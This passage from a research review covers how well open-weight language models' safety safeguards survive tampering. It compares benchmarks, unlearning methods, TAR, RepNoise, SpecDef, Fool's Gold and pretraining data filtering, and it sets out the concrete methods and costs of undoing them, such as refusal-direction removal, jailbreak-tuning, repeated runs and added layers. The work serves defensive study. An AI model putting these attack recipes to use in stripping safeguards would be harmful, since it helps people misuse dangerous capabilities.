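A filtered model also has to be compared with its own unfiltered counterpart. Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which took 126 steps at the highest learning rate, 12.6 times Llama's 10. That ratio doesn't measure the effect of filtering, because the model isn't a Llama and its unfiltered counterpart can't learn effectively at rates below 10⁻⁵. Under the plain gradient descent described earlier, the filtered model needed only 1.2 times as many updates as that counterpart on the training questions,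 though the gap was wider on new questions.

Using a closely related model as the baseline can change the ratio. The paper calls the base model Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another. A separate run on an untreated model labelled Llama 3 took an average of 16 steps at the highest rate, not 10. Using 16 as the baseline would reduce TAR's ratio from 6.6 to 4.1.

An untreated model shows how much effort inversion would take if the intervention had achieved nothing. *UNO* (2025) used the other baseline, a model that never had the knowledge, for image generators, which take little enough compute to retrain. After 50 updates of relearning on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than a model retrained without them, but on photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model produced more. Resistance to relearning evidently depends on the data, so a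 result on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

### TamperBench: the damage within a fixed search

Hossain and colleagues held the attacker's search fixed and measured how harmful the model became. They tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. The nine attacks included harmful and harmless fine-tuning (each done both with LoRA and by updating all the weights), training in other languages, and training on examples that contain jailbreaks. One attack changed activations without training.

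For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues scored the results for harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant. They kept the highest-scoring combination that lowered the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of ability, by at most a tenth. Without that limit, the search found a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

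Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, in which the training data puts helpfulness in conflict with safety training. It averaged 0.84, while ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. In early tests on larger models, LoRA on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

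Only one hardened model, the TAR version, had a clearly lower worst score, by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original. About a third of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another hardened model, trained with CRL (a method related to representation rerouting), did somewhat better against harmless fine-tuning, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.35, but no better against hostile attacks.

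Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the attacked models averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

These scores show that someone can break a model within the search, but not how little effort that takes. Each model goes through 360 training or steering runs, 40 for each of nine attacks, and a score of 0.85 doesn't show whether the first run would have been enough. Hossain and colleagues report the average over hostile attacks as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. That average was 0.76 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for its base version, although their worst scores were only 0.04 apart. In the Llama family, post-trained models were slightly easier to turn harmful than base models, so the benchmark doesn't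 show whether post-training helps in general.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit: what the attacker gains

A cost is easier to judge alongside what it buys. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two scores:

accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model answers

The safety gap is the product of the two scores after someone removes the safeguards, minus their product before. The first score uses WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit reads the answer from the probabilities of the four options, so the score reflects the model's knowledge even if it would refuse to answer. For the second score, the researchers had another model write 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, without answers.

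The tests covered Llama 3 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered models answered up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, multiplying that rise by accuracy would give a gap of about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Nearly all of the gap exists because the altered models answer more requests, and it grows with size because larger models answer more accurately.

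The method of removal also affected how capable the model remained. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction caused no noticeable loss.

The product is a crude measure. A model guessing at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so it would score 0.25 if it answered every request. The researchers warn that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones about the same subject. They also didn't test any models designed to resist tampering, so they haven't yet shown with the toolkit whether such a design reduces the gap.

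### A specification with the budget written in

Cost becomes a requirement once someone states how much an attacker may spend and how much of the capability may return. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, do this in a pair of inequalities. They work at the AI company Reflection and wanted a way to remove a dangerous capability from a finished model after a test had flagged it. If θ₀ is the original model and θ the edited one, the edit succeeds if

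loss of other abilities, from θ₀ to θ ≤ ε

and

the highest value of M_f(cast(a(θ))), over all attacks a in A(B) and all formats f in F ≤ τ

The attacker applies an attack a to the edited model θ, choosing from the set A(B) of attacks within budget B. The function "cast" rounds the resulting weights to the precision at which the model will run. M_f is the model's score on the removed capability when the questions are in format f. The score must stay at or below τ for every attack in A(B) and every question format f.

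The cost to invert is the smallest budget B at which the second inequality fails. The earlier resistance condition from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also had a budget and a threshold, but it left out formats and precision, which both turned out to matter.

Proud and Fram tested the specification with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge: facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to write working programs in Perl. They used public models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, mostly Qwen3-8B. No method they tried met the whole specification.

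### Other ways of asking

Some models failed before any attack on their weights. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and to give a plausible wrong answer if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the copies whether each one was right. When the suggestions included the correct answer, the copies rated it highest 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

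So the copies still held the facts, but an attacker would have gained little from using them this way. Over all 159 questions, the copies chose correctly 83.7% of the time, while taking the small model's most common suggestion would have been correct 85.2% of the time.

RMU's results also depended on the test. Its deepest edits cut accuracy to 47–60% when the test compared the probabilities of different completions of a sentence, but asking for a yes or no still identified the true answer every time. All 24 versions of RMU in this experiment also damaged other abilities more than the specification allowed.

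A third defence, decoy direction optimisation, tries to mislead attackers about which direction controls refusal. Five of twelve attempts produced models that passed the initial checks. Removing up to three directions then cut their refusal rates from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. Afterwards, the models could name the right director for 0% to 46% of the test questions, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. But when given four options, they ranked the right director first at least 94% of the time. Proud and Fram can't tell whether the defence protected the facts or the attack damaged the models, because they aimed the attack only at refusal. An attack aimed at recall might have recovered more.

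### Too little removed, then too much

Meeting one of the two inequalities makes the other harder to meet, and with Perl there was almost no room to meet both. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems that the model solved declined slowly and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. With RepNoise, the share collapsed in a single step, and the model's success at Bash, another language, later fell by more than 20 percentage points, although the limit was 10. A developer can't use the probability that the model assigns to correct Perl code to decide when to stop, because at similar values some methods had destroyed the skill and others had barely affected it.

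Editing a single layer reduced Perl ability more gradually. In all five such runs, the model lost about half of its Perl ability while staying within the limits on other skills. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. For instance, a model that had dropped from solving 94% of the problems to 44% would have recovered to at least 69%. Eight examples are too few to learn a language from, so the edit must have left most of the skill in place.

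### When rounding hides a recovery

Precision can mislead a tester in either direction. Training programs usually store weights as 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly publish weights rounded to a 16-bit format called bf16. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.00003. Ten training steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ change a weight by roughly 0.00001, which is lost in rounding, while ten steps at 10⁻⁵ change it by about 0.0001, which is large enough to remain.

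Proud and Fram attacked a model that had lost some of its ability in Perl, using 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples, and tested each result at both precisions. With eight examples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 82% of the recovered performance was missing in the 16-bit test (95% interval: 51% to 107%). At learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, nearly all of the recovered performance remained in that test whenever the attack had clearly worked.

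An attacker could break the safeguard just by raising the learning rate or keeping the 32-bit weights, but a tester who tried only low learning rates and measured the results in 16 bits would conclude that it had held. Saving a model in 16 bits can also weaken unlearning. In early runs with two unlearning methods, the drop in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit model than in the model measured during training.

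However, the number of lost changes doesn't predict the effect. In another test, on a small model with its refusals trained away, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the changes to the weights, but the number of harmful requests the model answered, out of 200, changed by no more than eight. The only reliable test is to run the model with the exact precision and software that people will use.

### Direction training and eight steps of fine-tuning

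Changing the type of attack exposed another weakness. Proud and Fram trained three copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors. During this training they removed the refusal direction in nearly every layer, so the copies had to learn to refuse without it. Three other copies had ordinary refusal training. When Proud and Fram then searched for directions to remove, the specially trained copies kept 89% to nearly 100% of their refusals, and the ordinary ones kept none.

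Fine-tuning undid the special training in all six models. After eight steps, the smallest budget tested, each model refused no more than 20% of the questions and still wrote mostly coherent answers. The special training might have helped the models withstand a few steps of fine-tuning, but the experiment couldn't detect resistance that lasted fewer than eight. If A(B) had contained only direction removal, the training would have looked close to a success.

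### Looking for the right weights first

Proud and Fram also tried four methods that first locate a piece of knowledge in the model and then edit only that part. In principle, this should remove more of the target with less harm to everything else.

- One method split a 67-million-weight model into components and deleted those tied to a given fact. Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged related facts, even on the examples used to tune the method.
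- A similar method on Qwen3-1.7B lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged related facts. Ordinary RMU removed about 70 points, although the researchers didn't check its side effects at that depth.
- PISCES, which edits selected features of a model, resisted relearning better than RMU did. But so did several edits to randomly chosen features, so the careful selection may have contributed nothing.
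- Resetting the model's internal vectors for 140 names cut its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in vectors from a similar model restored it to 77–82%. Those vectors carried knowledge of their own, since they also raised a model trained without the facts from 3% to 60%.

The researchers didn't report relearning attacks on the film-fact edits because the same attacks had failed to restore half of what RMU removed. If an attack can't undo a method known to be weak, its failure against another method is no evidence that the other method is strong. They also tried to teach eight invented facts to the model edited with PISCES. It learned five and the original model learned six, so the edited model's resistance to relearning did not come from a complete inability to learn.

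Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model can't by itself support the argument that an open-weight release is safe. They tested only harmless subjects, on small and medium-sized models. Stronger attacks would only reinforce the conclusion.

### Who sets the budget and the threshold

The specification does not set B, τ or ε, so the result can depend on who chooses them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reviewed the public safety reports for Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek's R1, and found no sign that any of the three developers had tested its models with the safeguards removed. Omitting that test amounts to setting B to zero. In the same year, OpenAI simulated an attacker with several million dollars.

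A sensible budget B depends on the threat. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from deliberate attacks. For accidental misuse, B could cover the fine-tuning that ordinary customers do. A safeguard that survived a few thousand steps on harmless data would be worth having even if an expert could remove it. For deliberate attacks, B has to match what a plausible attacker would spend, but it needn't exceed what the same help would cost elsewhere.

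Choosing τ takes knowledge of the harm. For example, deciding what score on a biology test corresponds to real help for a novice takes specialists and perhaps secret information. A developer also benefits from a small budget and a lenient threshold, since both make a release easier to justify. This is a good reason for someone else to set the numbers, or at least approve them before the developer sees the results.

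### Training for the test

Once a budget and a list of attacks are public, developers can optimise for them. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences against a weakened attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data containing only 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, tuning one of the defences, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so Booster would have comfortably passed a test that listed only the weak attack. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model they tested scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

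Defences also tend to fail against attacks of a type they weren't designed for. The copies of Qwen3-8B that Proud and Fram trained against direction removal failed against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that removing the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B bypassed SEAM, a defence against fine-tuning, more than 70% of the time on three sets of harmful requests. The attack remained effective when the attacker could try only a few settings.

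A tester can reduce the problem by searching for new attacks after the developer has finished the defence, as Hossain and colleagues did when they reran their searches on the tuned models. A regulator could also publish the budget and threshold but keep some attacks and question formats private. Outsiders then couldn't check whether the private attacks were any good, so the regulator would need to show that those attacks can break models already known to be weak.

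## Raising the cost in a finished model, and the limits proved so far

Developers may still be able to make a model's safeguards harder to undo after it has learned something dangerous. Researchers have tried simulating attacks during training, scrambling the activations that harmful answers rely on, moving the weights far from their old values, and making the model unstable to train. Outsiders have broken the best-known of these methods. A theorem now shows that an attacker can get around one group of them by adding little to the model.

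### Simulated attacks and noise

The best-known method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Like the task blocking that Henderson and colleagues tried on a tiny model, it trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. As *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* sets it out, TAR minimises

(average of T(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a) + λ × R(θ)

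where a(θ) is the model's weights after attack a. T measures how harmful the attacked model is. In the version for weapons knowledge, T is low when the attacked model is still unsure what comes next in dangerous text. R keeps the unattacked model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were, and λ sets how much that matters. TAR starts from a model that has already been through unlearning, so its job is to make the unlearning last.

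SEAM, a related defence, trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points the opposite way from the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker then takes a training step that makes the model better at harmful answers, the same step should make it worse at everything else.

RepNoise trains a model without simulating attacks. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful answers, preserve its abilities on harmless tasks, and push its activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, describes the goal as reducing the mutual information between the activations and the harmful text, so that an attacker has less to recover.

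Both methods did well in their developers' own tests. TAR's developers tried 28 attacks and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A model treated with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, although its developers noted that high learning rates could break the defense.

### Five runs instead of one

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated these tests on the models the two teams had released, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original tests had always presented in the same order. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful model from five shuffled runs was about as harmful as the unprotected Llama 2 model after the same attack. The original result fell within the range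 of the five runs, so the developers had reported it correctly, but an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the most harmful model.

TAR failed in the same way. Its developers reported that two of three attacks recovered nothing and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

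They also investigated why some runs failed. The TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and they suspect the resulting jump in the weights wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. A routine change to the training schedule prevented the jump, and the attack then worked consistently. TAR's protection seems to have depended partly on the attacker training carelessly.

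The safeguard had other problems. The first released version of the TAR model did no better than guessing on the biology questions in the standard test format, but scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format. The second version fixed this, but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also helped more often with other kinds of harm, answering 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%.

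Qi and colleagues want developers to state which attacks a safeguard should survive, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not every possible attack. The published version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes TAR as withstanding "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", a more modest claim than the 5,000-step result. A newer testing framework, *TamperTest*, measures safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run, so that a result doesn't depend on when the tester stops.

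In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that defences built to resist fine-tuning can also fail against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

### Moving the weights further away

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it leaves a model's weights close to their old values. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted pictures, so they could compare unlearned models with models that had never seen those pictures. This comparison is usually missing for language models.

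The main experiment tested methods for making a network forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. A network that had never trained on those photographs classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including representation rerouting, brought accuracy down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on only the other photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% for some of the unlearned networks, but stayed the same for the network that had never trained on them.

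The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights the least, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. So Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods to push the old and new networks apart:

- Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the network on the pictures it should keep.
- Distance regularization adds a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the old weights.
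- The third method trains the network so that a point halfway between the old and new weights performs badly.

The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The third, which had moved the weights less, did less well. TAR added no resistance in this setting. The most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new pictures.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a language model's weights can move them far without changing any output, and in BERT-Tiny rescaling made relearning faster. Adding noise and retraining probably helps because it destroys what the old weights stored, and distance is a sign that this has happened. Rosati and colleagues also doubt that distance will help much with large pretrained models, whose weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. Nobody has shown that the result for small image classifiers holds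 for these large models.

### Making the harmful task badly conditioned

Another approach leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes fine-tuning inefficient. The model's error is like a landscape with a direction for each weight and a height equal to the error, and fine-tuning moves downhill. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes in a given direction, and a matrix called the Hessian records it for every direction. The Hessian's condition number, κ, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest.

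Suppose there are two directions, one with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1, so κ is 100. Large steps overshoot the bottom in the steep direction, so the learning rate has to be around 1/100. At that rate, each step removes only 1% of the remaining distance in the flat direction, and removing 99% of it takes 459 steps. If the steep direction had curvature 10, it would take 44 steps.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this idea to define an immunized model. The developer releases a network that turns inputs into features, and the attacker trains one new layer on top of it for a harmful task. The network counts as immunized if it makes κ much larger for the harmful task than training on the raw inputs would, doesn't make κ larger for the permitted task, and still performs well on the permitted task. Two penalties push κ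 the right way during training. If the singular values of the Hessian are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the penalties are

- for the permitted task: ½ × (largest σ² − average σ²)
- for the harmful task: 2 ÷ (average σ² − smallest σ²)

The first penalty is smallest when all the singular values are equal, and the second shrinks as the smallest singular value falls further below the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that small enough training steps on either penalty alone move κ in the intended direction if the largest and smallest singular values are unique.

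Whether a network can satisfy both requirements depends on the data. Suppose the inputs have two features, and the harmful task has curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, while the permitted task has 1 and 4. Both tasks have a κ of 4. Doubling the first feature multiplies its curvature by four. The harmful task then has curvatures of 16 and 1, so its κ rises to 16, while the permitted task has 4 and 4, so its κ falls to 1. But if both tasks had started with 4 and 1, both would have ended with a κ of 16. Zheng and colleagues find that immunization is impossible when the two datasets vary most along the same directions, in the same order. Data on dangerous and legitimate biology presumably overlap a great deal in these directions and their order.

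The protection in this example removes nothing from the model, and halving the first feature would undo it. The analysis also assumes a linear network and an attacker who trains only the last layer, by plain gradient descent. The penalties still worked on two standard kinds of image network, to which the theory doesn't strictly apply.

A follow-up, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), reports tests in which a new method, BECON, slowed but didn't prevent harmful fine-tuning of language models by an attacker with full control of the weights. Under the strongest attacks, models protected with TAR and RepNoise were about as harmful as the BECON model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) applies the same idea to unlearning. Its method repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones, because untrained networks usually have higher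 condition numbers than trained ones.

### SpecDef: the same outputs with steeper curvature

Rosati and colleagues took this approach much further with SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which they introduced in the paper that counted relearning steps at five learning rates. They wanted to be able to increase the number of steps as much as they liked. They turned to curvature because the alternative was to trap the attacker in a bad solution that training can't escape, and such traps are rare in deep networks and hard to find.

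Let L be the largest curvature, d the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and ε the error the attacker will accept. For a bowl-shaped landscape, the best general method that uses only gradients comes with a guarantee of success after about

√(2Ld² / ε) − 1 steps

so making L a million times larger multiplies this number by a thousand. The formula describes the worst case. It shows how the guarantee weakens as curvature grows, but a particular attack may need fewer steps.

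The rescaling that changed the step counts of the *Deep Ignorance* models can also make a finished model's safety training harder to undo without changing its outputs. If a model uses only the product of two weights, q and k, changing q from 1 to 1,000 and k from 1 to 1/1,000 makes the curvature along k, which depends on q², a million times higher. Any learning rate above about 0.000002 then makes k overshoot further with every step until the model breaks. A lower rate avoids this, but in a larger model it would barely move the other weights, and rounding might erase the changes.

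SpecDef does the same to whole matrices. It picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a number α, and inserts a new layer after each to cancel the multiplication. Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a weight matrix times factors that depend on the surrounding layers. These factors can be small if the directions in neighbouring layers don't line up, so SpecDef changes several layers and several singular values in each.

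The procedure needs no training data and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. Even with α set to one billion, scores on general tests changed by no more than about a point.

The researchers then attacked versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results at the lowest learning rate they tried, averaged over three runs. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's task or when its perplexity doubled, which they defined as collapse.

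| α | Relearning hazardous biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No SpecDef | 120 steps, score 62% | 293 steps, score 62% |
| 1,000 | 176 steps, score 42%, some runs collapsed | 33 steps, score 67%, some runs collapsed |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, score 20%, all collapsed | 13 steps, score 62%, some runs collapsed |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, score 22%, all collapsed | 10 steps, score 4%, all collapsed |

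With α at a million, every run at every learning rate destroyed the model before the attacker got anything useful from it. None of the earlier defences the paper tested did this. But a smaller α could make the model easier to misuse. At 1,000, harmful fine-tuning reached its target in about a ninth of the usual number of steps, because the larger gradients sped up learning without always breaking the model. With gpt-oss-20b, an α of 1,000 likewise cut one attack from 580 steps to 16, while 10,000 made every run collapse.

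Rosati and colleagues tried three training methods that take curvature into account. All three failed once α was high enough, though such methods might be expected to do better than others. The most successful, Muon, worked at an α of 1,000 but collapsed in every run at 100,000.

SpecDef hinders harmless training as much as harmful training, so it fails the optional trainability condition that Rosati and colleagues had set for immunized models. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as a criminal retraining it for harm. They also acknowledge that someone who recognises what SpecDef has done to a model could reverse it. They didn't try to disguise the change, because they had found a more general problem.

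### The limit theorem

Take a network with n layers of weights, and let M be the largest singular value in any of them. For any whole number k, the theorem states that adding at most (k − 1)n layers is enough to reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

while the network's outputs stay the same. If M is a million, n extra layers bring it down to 1,000, 2n bring it down to 100, and 5n bring it down to 10. The attacker pays by having to train a larger model, and the size grows only in proportion to k. To make the attacker double k, the defender has to square M.

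Rosati and colleagues back this with a second theorem about which defences it applies to. The theorem assumes limits on the size of the inputs, on how much the parts of the network between the weight matrices amplify signals, and on the first two derivatives of those parts. Under these assumptions, a defence that keeps the outputs unchanged can raise curvature without limit only by altering the weight matrices. The result extends to modern language models under further technical conditions on components such as attention and normalisation.

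The theorems therefore cover SpecDef and any other defence that preserves a model's outputs and relies on unlimited curvature. Rosati and colleagues extend the limit to every method that works by making harmful training take longer. This claim depends on their case against traps and distance, which is persuasive but isn't a proof. TAR and RepNoise change what the model computes, so they fall outside the strict statement. However, the enormous gradients that Qi and colleagues saw suggest that some of TAR's protection came from curvature. The theorems don't apply to a defence that succeeds in removing knowledge.

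The limit theorem also concerns only the singular values. It doesn't prove that fine-tuning will succeed once they are smaller, so Rosati and colleagues relied on experiments to show that. When SpecDef changed a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, adding one layer was enough to make relearning work again at an α of 100,000, two at a million, and three at a billion.

Undoing SpecDef took more computing resources when it had changed every layer, because moderately large singular values multiply from one layer to the next. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose safeguard normally fails within ten training steps. SpecDef had already increased it from 360 million weights to 876 million. To undo the defence, the attacker needed a model about four times larger than that at an α of 100,000, six times at a million and ten times at ten million. A hundredfold increase in α therefore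 made the attacker's model only two and a half times larger. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which many gaming computers can handle, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle to a hobbyist, though not to a government. It is less clear how the number of steps in an attack changes with model size. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats the cost of an attack as the cost per step times the number of steps, and reports no known rigorous study of how either factor affects safeguards as models grow.

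Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend methods like theirs for preventing accidental misuse. They suggest encryption, or hardware that controls how a model runs, for security against determined attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a compromise in which the developer publishes most of the weights but protects a small set that matters for safety, for instance by encrypting it. It assumes an attacker with one high-end GPU and about 100 harmful examples. Such a model is no longer fully open, and the protection works only if the attacker can't change the protected weights.

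### Fool's Gold: wrong answers after the refusals are gone

A developer could also assume that an attacker will remove the refusals, and train the model to be less useful without them. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally as released but to give fluent, confident and wrong instructions once someone removes the refusal direction. If many of the attacked model's answers contain a mistake that would ruin the procedure, and nothing shows which ones, an attacker who follows any of them risks an expensive failure.

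The method simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to give false answers only in that state. Separate training terms preserve the unattacked model's refusals and harmless answers. To test whether the simulation mattered, Russinovich taught Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. A model trained under the simulated attack produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% after it. A model trained without the simulation produced it in 78.31% before the attack and 0.14% after.

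Russinovich then applied the full method to eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. That was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. Another language model made most of these judgements, which adds some uncertainty.

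An attacker can do better by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. With 64 answers per request, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests to Qwen3-14B and 62.5% of those to Qwen3.5-27B. For the larger model, the defence makes single answers unreliable but does little to stop an attacker who combines many.

Russinovich also tried to repair the attacked Qwen3-14B by fine-tuning it on correct answers to harmless questions, and gave an undefended model the same attack and fine-tuning for comparison. The undefended model's figures after repair are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

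| Repair | Flawed answers, defended | Flawed answers, undefended | Gap in points | Critical details correct, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 20.4% | 63.0 | 16.3% |
| 300 steps | 60.3% | 43.8% | 16.5 | 15.6% |
| 3,000 steps | 42.4% | 34.1% | 8.3 | 16.0% |

The defence's effect shrank as the repair budget grew, and it was still shrinking at 3,000 steps. This was partly because the training made the undefended model worse. The results in the last column are better for the defender. The repaired model made fewer fatal mistakes because its answers had become vaguer, and it got no more of the critical details right. An undefended model with no repair got about 52% of them right. This lack of recovery is unusual, because training on unrelated data has often brought back knowledge that unlearning had hidden, and multiple-choice tests showed that this model still had its knowledge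 too.

Fine-tuning on hazardous data worked better. Russinovich collected answers to 100 dangerous requests from another company's model, whose refusals had already been removed, and fine-tuned the defended model on them without checking their accuracy. Flawed answers fell to 29.5%, and correct details rose to 38.0%. The undefended model reached 37.9% correct details after the same training, so on this measure the defence no longer had any effect. When the collected answers contained deliberate errors, training on them did not improve the defended model's accuracy. An attacker therefore needs an outside source of mostly correct information, and any capable open model without working safeguards could be one.

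By the usual measure, Fool's Gold does not make the model harder to invert, because the refusals are as easy to remove as before. It makes inversion harder only if "restores" means getting help that works. It also does nothing against someone who jailbreaks the released model with a prompt, because the false answers appear only after the refusal direction has been removed.

The false answers could themselves be dangerous. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download a modified copy without knowing its history could also receive confident falsehoods, so Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defence. Developers also cannot add the defence to a model that is already public, because an attacker could use the original.

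## Keeping the capability out from the start

Defences added to a finished model have to remove or suppress a capability the model already has. If the model never learned the dangerous material, there is nothing for fine-tuning to recover, which is why the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls measures that act before the weights exist "uniquely durable". An attacker can still teach the model the missing material, so the durability depends on how many resources that takes.

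### Filtering the pretraining data

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on the kinds of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to matter and went straight into the training set.
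2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of the later material. The weak version used the classifier on the later material and removed 5% of it. The classifier took about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology, and the filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions that required them to complete an answer instead of picking a letter.

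O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the same 24,453 documents for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the best models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid representation rerouting but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is what we would expect if the knowledge was absent and not just hidden.

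### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not very many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200 GPU and costs about $50. That is less than Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023 to remove the refusals from a model ten times larger.

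The number of steps also depends on what the attacker trains on. In their 126-step attack, Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model on multiple-choice questions instead of scientific documents, so the model may have improved partly by getting better at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when an attack on their models' activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to complete the answers.

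The greater obstacle for an attacker is probably the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used documents from WMDP for their attack, and WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. They suggest that an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the computing bill, to assemble good material. Nobody has measured how good the material has to be.

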